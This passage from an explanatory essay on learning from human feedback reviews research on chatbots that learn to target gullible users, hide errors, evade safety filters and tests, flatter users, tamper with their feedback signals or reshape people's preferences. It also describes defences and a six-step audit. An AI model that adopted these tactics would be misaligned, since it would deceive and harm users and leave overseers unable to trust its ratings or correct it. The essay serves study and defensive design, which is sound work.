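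The model learned to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. With equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, it targeted people whose favourite colour was red when that was the only sign that they were gameable. When the opening messages were identical, it could distinguish the two groups only by how the conversation went, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

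So few users may have had so much influence partly because of how the software picked its examples. If all of the 2% of users gave top ratings to harmful replies, and the software chose from all conversations together, their conversations would make up almost a third of the top sixteenth. Real feedback can also be lopsided, as it was for Cobot.

### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy task. But they did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

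The other safeguard was a second language model that read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the thumbs-up examples. This often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter worked best in every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model being trained from falsely claiming success, but that model then learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. The filter missed this even though it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding one was deceptive. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

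Standard tests also missed the targeting. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble messages from those users. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning didn't reliably reveal the targeting either.

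Simulated users are useful for this kind of experiment because researchers know exactly which replies earn good ratings. The results show that models trained with a common method can find a weakness in the feedback, exploit it selectively and get past plausible safeguards. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved more harmfully after training.

The experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, or how fast a commercial model would learn to give that encouragement when its developer also trains it on many other signals. The booking tool failed every time, and users in the advice task who took the harmful action always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, and reply that a small minority of gameable users is enough. That reply is reasonable, but real people in such a minority would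 probably rate less consistently than a model following a prompt, which would make them harder to target.

### Thumbs and hearts from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

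The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts more of the blame on feedback, saying that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to 29 April.

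The thumbs may therefore have contributed, but it isn't clear how much, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't compare the update with a version that left out the new signal. The episode is better evidence of a weakness in testing. Automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs, the same kind of report that the update was trained to earn. A model that gets better at collecting thumbs will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its users are better off.

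*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a more controlled case at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained chat models on a mix of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They randomly assigned real users to one of three versions, which gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

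| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest absolute gain was from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version that put the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user's last message was unclear. The model was creating the moment at which people tend to give good reports, much like an assistant that asks about comfort only after supper.

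The goodbyes can't explain much of the gain, however. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to earn a heart, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It's hard to tell from hearts alone whether that was an improvement. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later, but that correlation doesn't show that training a model to earn hearts makes people more satisfied. They also write in their introduction that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which doesn't fit a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

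The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a message that turns them down. Filtering the data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset this bias. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

### Rigging the choice of objective

An agent can also steer what it learns about its objective. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that learns its reward function from people while already acting on it. In their example, a child asks one of her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever aim that parent names. Banking is easier to achieve, so she will score 10 if her aim is banking and 1 if it is medicine.

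Suppose she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". If she wants the highest score on whatever aim she ends up with, she asks her mother, even if doing so carries a penalty of 1, because 9 as a banker is still more than 1 as a doctor. Yet the penalty makes her worse off by either standard, since a banker would get 9 instead of 10 and a doctor 0 instead of 1. She is choosing an aim by choosing whom to ask, rather than learning what she should do.

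Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the following average is the same for every policy π:

Σₕ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probability that the process gives each one after h. In the example, asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's, so the process is riggable.

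Suppose that the four possible combinations of answers are equally likely. Each aim then has an even chance whichever parent she asks, so the average is the same and the process is unriggable. Her choice still matters when the parents disagree, because whom she asks then determines her aim. Asking reveals a fact that was settled beforehand only if the parents are certain to agree. Armstrong and colleagues call a process of this last kind uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends on the environment and not on what the agent does.

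An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

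A heating assistant could behave like the child. Suppose the resident of an old house wants 21 °C and her lodger wants 17 °C, which is much easier to provide. An assistant that scores itself on whichever preference it hears will ask the lodger. It may also avoid asking anyone. In a simulation of the career example, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that hadn't asked remained half committed to each aim. It immediately pursued the banker's money, expecting 4.9 points, and scored −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent with an uninfluenceable process scored 0.9.

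Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the objective by what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. They compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what somebody wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If it refers to what somebody will write in an hour, the agent can affect it, perhaps by writing the message itself. If it refers to what somebody would have written in an hour had the agent stayed switched off, the agent gains nothing by writing its own message.

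The agent then has to estimate an answer that nobody gave, and the designer has to choose the default and define what counts as asking. The method also conflicts with letting people make changes while the agent is running, which designers usually want. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify during that time will almost certainly be riggable. The resident should be able to turn the dial down when the gas price rises, but an assistant rewarded for meeting her latest target has a reason to persuade her to choose an easy one.

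### Which preferences count when they change

Even a perfect record of the resident's preferences wouldn't settle what the assistant should do if it can also change them. Suppose it can either keep the house at 21 °C, which she rates 8 out of 10 every month, or lower the temperature to 18 °C over four months. She would now rate 18 °C a 2, but she will rate it a 9 once she is used to it. Her ratings average 5 during those four months.

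Carroll and colleagues examine this kind of problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Several answers that seem natural lead to different conclusions about the heating example.

| Which preferences count | Better choice here | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has now | 21 °C | The assistant stays tied to them even if she later changes her mind for good reasons |
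| Those she ends up with | 18 °C | The assistant has a reason to make her easy to please |
| Those she has at each moment, added up | 21 °C over one year, 18 °C over two | The answer depends on how far ahead the assistant looks |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | Depends on an estimate | Nobody observes them, and some heating pattern would have shaped them anyway |
| Both her present and later ones, with a veto for each | 21 °C | The rule blocks some changes she would be glad of afterwards |

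In the third row, keeping the house at 21 °C earns 96 points over a year, compared with 4 × 5 + 8 × 9 = 92 for lowering it. Over two years, keeping it at 21 °C earns 192 points and lowering it earns 200. A longer time horizon can therefore give an assistant more reason to change the person. In its first statement, OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which should discourage flattery that people soon regret but may also reward a system for shaping what satisfies them. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

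Carroll and colleagues compare eight formal answers and conclude that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The designer of a heating assistant can avoid part of the difficulty by asking the resident whether she wants to be influenced. If the resident wants to get used to 19 °C to save money, gradually getting her used to it becomes a target that she has set. But her consent is also a report that the assistant could influence.

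### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, leave open what people should want and try to remove the training incentive to tamper. In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and then receives feedback on that same action. If the action corrupts the feedback, the corruption counts in its favour. Decoupled approval breaks this connection:

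1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It draws an action, a, from its policy and separately draws a query, k, from the same policy. The query is also an action, but the agent only asks about it.
3. It carries out a, and the person says how much she would approve of k in state s.
4. The software makes k more or less likely in future, depending on her answer. It doesn't use the answer to judge a.

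Suppose the resident gives 6 points to running the boiler and 0 to editing the log. Editing the log adds 10 points to whatever answer the assistant receives next. The assistant currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action carried out | Recorded answer about heating | Recorded answer about editing |
|---|---|---|
| Run the boiler | 6 | 0 |
| Edit the log | 16 | 10 |
| Average | 11 | 5 |

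Ordinary training compares the score of 6 after heating with the 10 after editing, so it reinforces editing. With decoupled approval, the software compares the average scores, 11 for heating and 5 for editing. Both include the same 5 points of corruption, so the difference of 6 between them is accurate. The resident doesn't need to know that editing the log is tampering. She gives it a low score because it doesn't heat the house.

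The general argument is short. Let δ be her true approval of the query and c the corruption caused by the action. The average update is then

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

where ∇log π(k | s) is the change to the policy's settings that makes k more likely. The last term splits into a product because the software draws a and k independently. Its second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to one, so making some more likely makes others less likely. Only true approval affects the average update.

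Uesato and colleagues also make the agent myopic. Like a TAMER agent, it picks the action the person approves of most without adding up future signals, so it gains nothing by setting up a chance to tamper later.

In one simulated experiment, an agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks on the floor records its feedback. The agent can tamper with the feedback by pushing the blocks. An agent trained on ordinary rewards tampered in 78% of episodes and averaged 1.0 point of true reward. Adding a penalty from a tampering detector didn't help, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes.

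Two versions trained on approval without decoupling tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes. With decoupling, the figures fell to 6% and 12%, and the better version averaged 13.7 points. An agent with secure feedback averaged 14.8 points and disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it had no reason to. So most of the improvement came with myopic approval, and decoupling reduced tampering where the opportunity lay on the agent's ordinary route to the apples.

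Researchers at Google DeepMind have since developed the myopic part into a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that it aims to keep an agent's long-term plans within strategies people can predict, even if people can't tell when the agent has done something bad. In an online comment, Shah said he thought developers could use MONA almost immediately, but that it had a drawback that wasn't worth accepting while simpler training worked well enough.

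### What decoupling leaves unsolved

The experiments took the approval scores from a program that had learned the task with secure rewards. Real people would have to judge whether an action is good in the long run, and with decoupling that action would often be one the agent hasn't taken. The resident would have to say whether she would approve of running the boiler now, even though the assistant is doing something else. She may well find that harder than reporting that she is cold.

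The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount for every query. That assumption fails if an action specifically raises approval of itself, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing. Suppose the assistant can send the resident articles that praise its own articles. While they influence her, she gives 10 points to sending articles instead of 0, but still gives 6 to heating. If the assistant sends articles with probability p, its average recorded approval for doing so is 10p. Training therefore favours heating when p is below 0.6 and sending articles when p is above 0.6. This fits what Uesato and colleagues suspect but haven't proved, that decoupling may still work if such actions are rare enough to begin with.

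If the assistant replaces every answer with "comfortable", no training method can recover what the resident wants. Decoupling also doesn't determine who should answer or when. If the assistant still asks only after supper, it will learn nothing about her mornings, even if she accurately judges every action it asks about.

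## Adding a second source and auditing the reports

If the assistant asks about comfort only after supper, its log contains no morning answers, so studying the log more closely won't expose the bias. A designer can find random errors within a single channel because repeated answers will sometimes differ. An error that affects every answer the same way doesn't produce such differences, so to find it the designer needs evidence from outside the channel or an assumption about how the channel fails.

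### Two worlds with the same reports

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function Cₛ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

In a state where the reward isn't corrupted, Cₛ leaves it unchanged. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so Cₛ turns every true reward into 1 there. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for the world it is actually in.

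Suppose the heating assistant keeps the house at either 17 °C or 21 °C each evening, and its log shows a 0 for every evening at 17 °C and a 1 for every evening at 21 °C. The log may be accurate, or the resident may be comfortable at 17 °C and miserable at 21 °C, with a software fault reversing every report. The log is the same in both cases, so the assistant will behave the same way. If it chooses 21 °C for 100 evenings, the resident will be comfortable on all of them in the first case and none in the second. If it alternates, the resident will be comfortable on 50 evenings in either case, and no strategy can guarantee more than that.

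The proof builds such a mirror image for every world. The mirrored world has true reward 1 − R(s) and corruption function C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x), so the agent observes

C⁻ₛ(1 − R(s)) = Cₛ(R(s))

which is what it observed before. Take any policy, and let G be the true reward it earns over t steps in the original world. In the mirrored world it sees the same things, acts the same way and earns t − G. If the highest possible total in the original world is M and the lowest is m, the highest possible total in the mirrored world is t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in one world and G − m in the other. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. But M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy. However clever the agent is, its worst-case regret is therefore at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

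Few designers would take the reversed log seriously, and Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising because they allowed every conceivable corruption function. A designer could start the assistant with a strong belief that the log is accurate, but further reports would never strengthen or weaken that belief, because both worlds give every report the same probability.

### What makes the true reward learnable

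The designer can rule out the mirrored world by assuming that only some states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that the observed reward is always right in a set of safe states, and that at most q of the other states can be corrupt. A robot's safe state might be the laboratory where its makers have checked the equipment.

These limits don't help much if each report comes from the state it describes, because no other state provides evidence against a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which only two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful and the agent can move anywhere it likes. An agent that knows about the possible corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can still have long-run regret of 90% of the maximum when there are ten unsafe states.

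It helps if the agent can learn about a state without being in it. Suppose the resident answers questions on wall panels in the study and the bedroom, and at most one panel records her answers wrongly. If each panel asks only about its own room, and the study panel records "uncomfortable" and the bedroom panel "comfortable", both records could be right or either one could be wrong. If instead each panel asks about both rooms, and both record that the study is uncomfortable and the bedroom comfortable, an error about either room would require both panels to be faulty, so the assistant can be certain that the records are right.

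If the panels had disagreed about the bedroom, the assistant would know that one was faulty but not which. A third panel in the kitchen would break the tie. If two panels could be faulty, three wouldn't be enough, because the faulty pair could outvote the good one, and four could split evenly. Five would always leave a correct majority. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to revisit every state can learn the true reward in a finite expected time if, for every state s′, at least one of these holds:

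- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When q was 1, the two agreeing panels were enough to settle the question, even though two is not more than 2q.

The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, and that all uncorrupted reports agree. Extra panels can therefore correct for a broken panel, but not for an error the resident makes in every room. If the resident has just walked home through snow and finds every room warm, all five panels will record the same misjudgement. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a biased person probably needs different assumptions, and that nothing can distinguish a world without corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

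A designer who can't get reports from elsewhere can limit the damage by making the agent optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among the options whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 heating schedules, one of which corrupts its own score, and at least 32 have a true reward of 0.968 or more. An agent that always picks the highest score may settle on the corrupt schedule and get no true reward. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.968 has about a 3% chance of choosing that schedule, and its expected regret is at most about 0.06 per step. This works only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues define a more general version for problems where the agent can't stay in one good state, but they consider it impractical to run.

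### Second sources and what they cost

In practice, a second source is usually a different kind of evidence from the first, and it has different errors.

| Source | Heating example | Its own errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | She puts on a jumper or moves the dial | The same action can have several causes, including habit and temptation | Little effort, but some loss of privacy |
| Physical sensor | A separate thermometer by her chair | Measures a stand-in, and may be badly placed | Equipment and upkeep |
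| Delayed follow-up | A question after the gas bill | Memory, and people who no longer answer | Weeks of waiting |
| Second person | A visitor says the house is cold | Different clothes, tastes and knowledge | Another person's time |
| AI judge | A language model reads her complaints | Biases it shares with other models | Cheap per judgement, but needs checking against known answers |

The best second source depends on the error the designer suspects. If an app displays 21 °C when the room is at 19 °C, a separate thermometer will reveal the error, provided it doesn't use the same faulty sensor. It won't reveal that the resident feels cold at 21 °C. A visitor can confirm that a window is open, but her report that she is chilly is weak evidence of how anyone else feels.

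Behaviour can have the same errors as a rating given at the time. Suppose the resident turns the dial up to 24 °C on most evenings and thanks the assistant for the warmth, but at breakfast she wishes the dial stopped at 21 °C. Her behaviour and her ratings agree, but both are misleading about what she wants on reflection. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) analyses this problem with an economic model in which a person first chooses a menu of options and later picks from it under temptation. Software that treats people as rational and ignores temptation can't learn their earlier preferences from their picks, but it can from their choices between menus. The designer could therefore ask the resident at breakfast whether she would like the dial to stop at 21 °C, an offer that somebody who simply likes 24 °C has no reason to accept.

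An AI judge that receives only the resident's own words adds no information about her comfort. It is more useful for outside facts, when it can read records she never sees. For example, a model with access to the booking tool's error messages could spot a false confirmation that the user can't detect.

Designers often ask several AI judges and take a majority vote, but the judges tend to be wrong about the same things. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

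k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among judges built from a single family of small models, which makes a large panel of them hardly better than one.

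Two sources with the same bias count as one, because the formula gives 1 when k = 2 and ρ = 1. Here ρ is the correlation between the sources' errors, not between their answers. Two accurate sources will agree most of the time because both are right, so the designer can estimate ρ only on cases where he knows the truth.

### Anchoring behaviour to one strong signal

Recommender systems collect a lot of behaviour but very few explicit reports. A reply may show interest or anger, and a click may show only curiosity. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) use a hidden variable V for whether a user values an item, and estimate the probability that she does (V = 1) given everything she did. To connect V to her behaviour, they pick one strong explicit signal, the anchor, whose meaning they assume they know. On Twitter, the anchor was the "See less often"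 option on notifications, and they assumed that nobody chooses it for something they value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users don't value half of their notifications. They choose "See less often" for 1% of all notifications, and only for ones they don't value, so the rate among unvalued notifications is 2%. If the rate among notifications that users shared with others is 0.1%, then 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%, of the shared ones were unvalued. The probability that a user valued a notification she shared is therefore 95%.

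The same calculation fails for clicks. People often open a tweet to find out what it is before they reject it, so the rate of "See less often" among clicked notifications might be 2.8%. The calculation would then imply that 140% of clicked notifications were unvalued. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with their simplest model, which assumed that a user's actions are independent of one another once her view of the item is known. It produced negative probabilities for almost every behaviour. When they let the chance of choosing "See less often" depend on whether the user had clicked or opened the notification, the estimates became plausible. The estimated probability that the user valued the item was 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video and 93% after a reply.

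The method requires the anchor to meet three conditions. The anchor has to be more likely for one value of V than for the other, whatever else the user did. No other behaviour in the model can depend on the anchor, which is a reasonable assumption if using it is usually the last thing the user does. And when the user does use it, it has to mean the same thing whatever they did before.

The method also needs an estimate of how often people click on things they don't value. Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users click on 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones, then 100 chosen notifications get 10 clicks. The 50 that users don't value get 3.5 of those clicks (7% of 50), so 65% of clicks are on something valued. This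 calculation doesn't use the anchor. For actions that come before the anchor, the result depends on a guess about random notifications, and Milli and colleagues describe this step as a rough heuristic.

The anchor plays the same role as a safe state in Everitt and colleagues' model. If the anchor is wrong, everything the software learns from it will be wrong too. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They tested whether the relationships between behaviours and value looked sensible, but not whether their estimates predicted what users say they value in a survey, which would be stronger evidence.

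For the heating assistant, the "too cold" button is a natural anchor. If the resident presses it only when she is cold, the software can use the presses to learn how strongly a jumper or a closed door suggests that she is cold. It should allow for her habit of checking the thermometer before she complains, or it may mistake checking the thermometer for a cause of feeling cold.

### Continuous capture and its privacy cost

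A device can also record what a person does all day. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that monitors the user's screen and decides when to offer help. It learns from whether the user accepts its suggestions, and from signs that she needed help it didn't offer, such as repeating the same operation.

Ten people used Coco for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515, on a scale where 1 means it offered help every time people wanted it and never otherwise. But Shao and colleagues calculated the score from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, dismissals and direct requests, the same sort of feedback that trained the assistant, so the study can't show whether watching the screen corrected errors in that feedback. A separate test, in which simulated users supplied the correct answers, comes closer. When the researchers removed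 Coco's accumulated record of the user's activity, its best score fell from 0.48 to 0.39 with one model, but only from 0.35 to 0.32 with another.

Shao and colleagues ran Coco's observer on local hardware, so raw screen images never left the participants' control. This reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, show that an outsider can infer what a personalised agent has retained about its user from the agent's choices. If an agent recommends vegetarian restaurants when nobody mentioned diet, the outsider can ask it to arrange catering and see whether it chooses vegetarian food again. Defences that altered only the agent's replies left much of the information recoverable, and stronger ones made the agent less useful. Similarly, a delivery company that asks the heating assistant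 for a convenient time could gradually learn when the house is empty.

Cameras and microphones also record visitors, and as Talebirad and colleagues point out, the user can't consent on their behalf. They recommend protecting an inference as carefully as the data it was drawn from, because somebody who shares her sleep records may not expect the software to infer an illness. If a designer needs a second source only to check the first, he could collect data from it for a few randomly chosen weeks, with the user's agreement, and then delete the data.

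### An audit in six steps

A second source is most useful as part of a planned audit. The order of the checks matters because the later ones are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

**Seeded questions.** The auditor starts with cases whose answers she already knows. She can press "too cold" 20 times, note when, and compare her notes with the log, or simulate a boiler fault and see whether the app shows it. For human raters or AI judges, she can plant answers that contain a known mistake. Seeded cases should resemble ordinary ones, because a model that exploits a few susceptible users can pass standard tests that look nothing like those users' messages. She can't know the answer to a question about comfort itself with certainty, so the closest substitute is an extreme case, such as a winter morning after the heating was off all night.

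**Repeat questions** measure how consistent a source's answers are. An AI judge should give the same verdict when the auditor swaps the order of two answers, but one of the stronger judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, however. If a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, two answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 74.5% for a source that is right 85% of the time, and also for one that is wrong 85% of the time. Only the seeded questions can show which kind of source the auditor has.

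In a full-view check, the auditor shows the resident everything about a sample of nights, including fault codes, gas use and the temperature in each room. The resident then judges those nights again. Because the same person judges the same night twice, most of the difference should come from what she couldn't see the first time. The auditor has to use random numbers to choose the nights, and the assistant shouldn't know in advance which ones they are, because it could then behave well on those nights alone.

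**Later ratings.** After the gas bill arrives, the auditor asks people to rate the same nights again and compares their answers with the immediate ratings. She should follow up a random selection of everyone who started using the assistant, because a survey of current users would leave out those who gave it up in disgust, and they may have the most to say.

**Results by subgroup.** An average can conceal serious harm to a few people. If an assistant misleads 75% of a susceptible 2% of users and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is about 2.5%. The auditor should compare groups by age, language and time of use. She should also examine the cases with unusually high ratings, because what sets the susceptible users apart may not be on her list. If she compares 20 groups with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, she should expect one false alarm on average, so she should check any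 group that stands out against a fresh sample.

**Removing the channel.** Finally, the auditor keeps the model fixed and withholds the reports. In Talebirad and colleagues' design for such a test, irrelevant text of similar length replaces what was withheld, so that a shorter prompt doesn't explain the difference, and the raters don't know which version they are judging. For the heating assistant, the auditor could have the assistant ignore the "too cold" button in randomly chosen weeks, with the resident's consent and a manual override. The auditor would measure comfort with a paper diary, since the button is the channel under test. If comfort is the same in both kinds of week, the reports may carry no useful information, or the assistant may be failing to use it.

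### How many checks are enough

Suppose the auditor is worried about a group that makes up 2% of users. The probability that a random sample of n users includes nobody from the group is 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 149, so a random sample of 149 users has a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group.

An audit can include such a user and still miss the failure. If the assistant misbehaves in three out of four conversations with these users, and the auditor reads one conversation from each person she samples, each conversation has a 1.5% chance of showing the failure. She then needs 199 users for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One bad conversation is also easy to dismiss as an accident. To study 30 people from the group, she would need to sample about 1,500 users or find a way to identify the group in advance.

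A clean result limits how common failures can be. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper confidence bound. For example, 60 nights without an unrecorded fault are compatible with unrecorded faults on up to about 5% of nights, and 300 clean nights lower the limit to about 1%.

The limit holds only if the checks are independent and the reviewer notices every failure. If a typical fault lasts a week, 60 consecutive nights amount to roughly nine independent checks, and the limit is closer to 30%. The auditor should therefore spread the checks over the whole winter. The seeded questions show how much the reviewer misses. If she catches only 80% of planted faults, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.8n), or about 6% for 60 independent nights.

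### From symptom to next check

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the table gives the likeliest failure and a check that could rule it out.

| Symptom | Likely failure | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises, but full-view judgements don't | Deceptive inflation | Find out what the raters couldn't see, and show it to them on a new random sample |
| The assistant does more to prove its work, and results get worse | Overjustification | Compare it with a version whose results the person can see without extra proof |
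| Repeated answers agree, but seeded answers are wrong | A systematic error in the channel | Use a second source with a different cause of error |
| The log doesn't match what the person says she reported | Tampering or a recording fault | Send a copy of each report to a log that the assistant can't edit |
| Reported comfort is higher when the assistant picks the time to ask | Biased choice of when to ask | Ask at random times |
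| Ratings are high at first and low a month later | A gap between approval and reflective benefit | Ask what changed her mind, and whether she knew it at the time |
| The average is good, but one group does badly | Targeting, or a report model that doesn't fit the group | Take a fresh sample from that group and read whole conversations |
| The system meets the target, but complaints continue | A poor stand-in for the hidden state | Record conditions that the target leaves out, such as humidity and clothing |
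| Fewer and fewer people answer | Fatigue, satisfaction or abandonment | Contact a random sample of the people who have gone quiet |
| Removing the reports changes nothing | Uninformative reports, or an assistant that ignores them | Give it opposite reports in the same situation and see whether its action changes |
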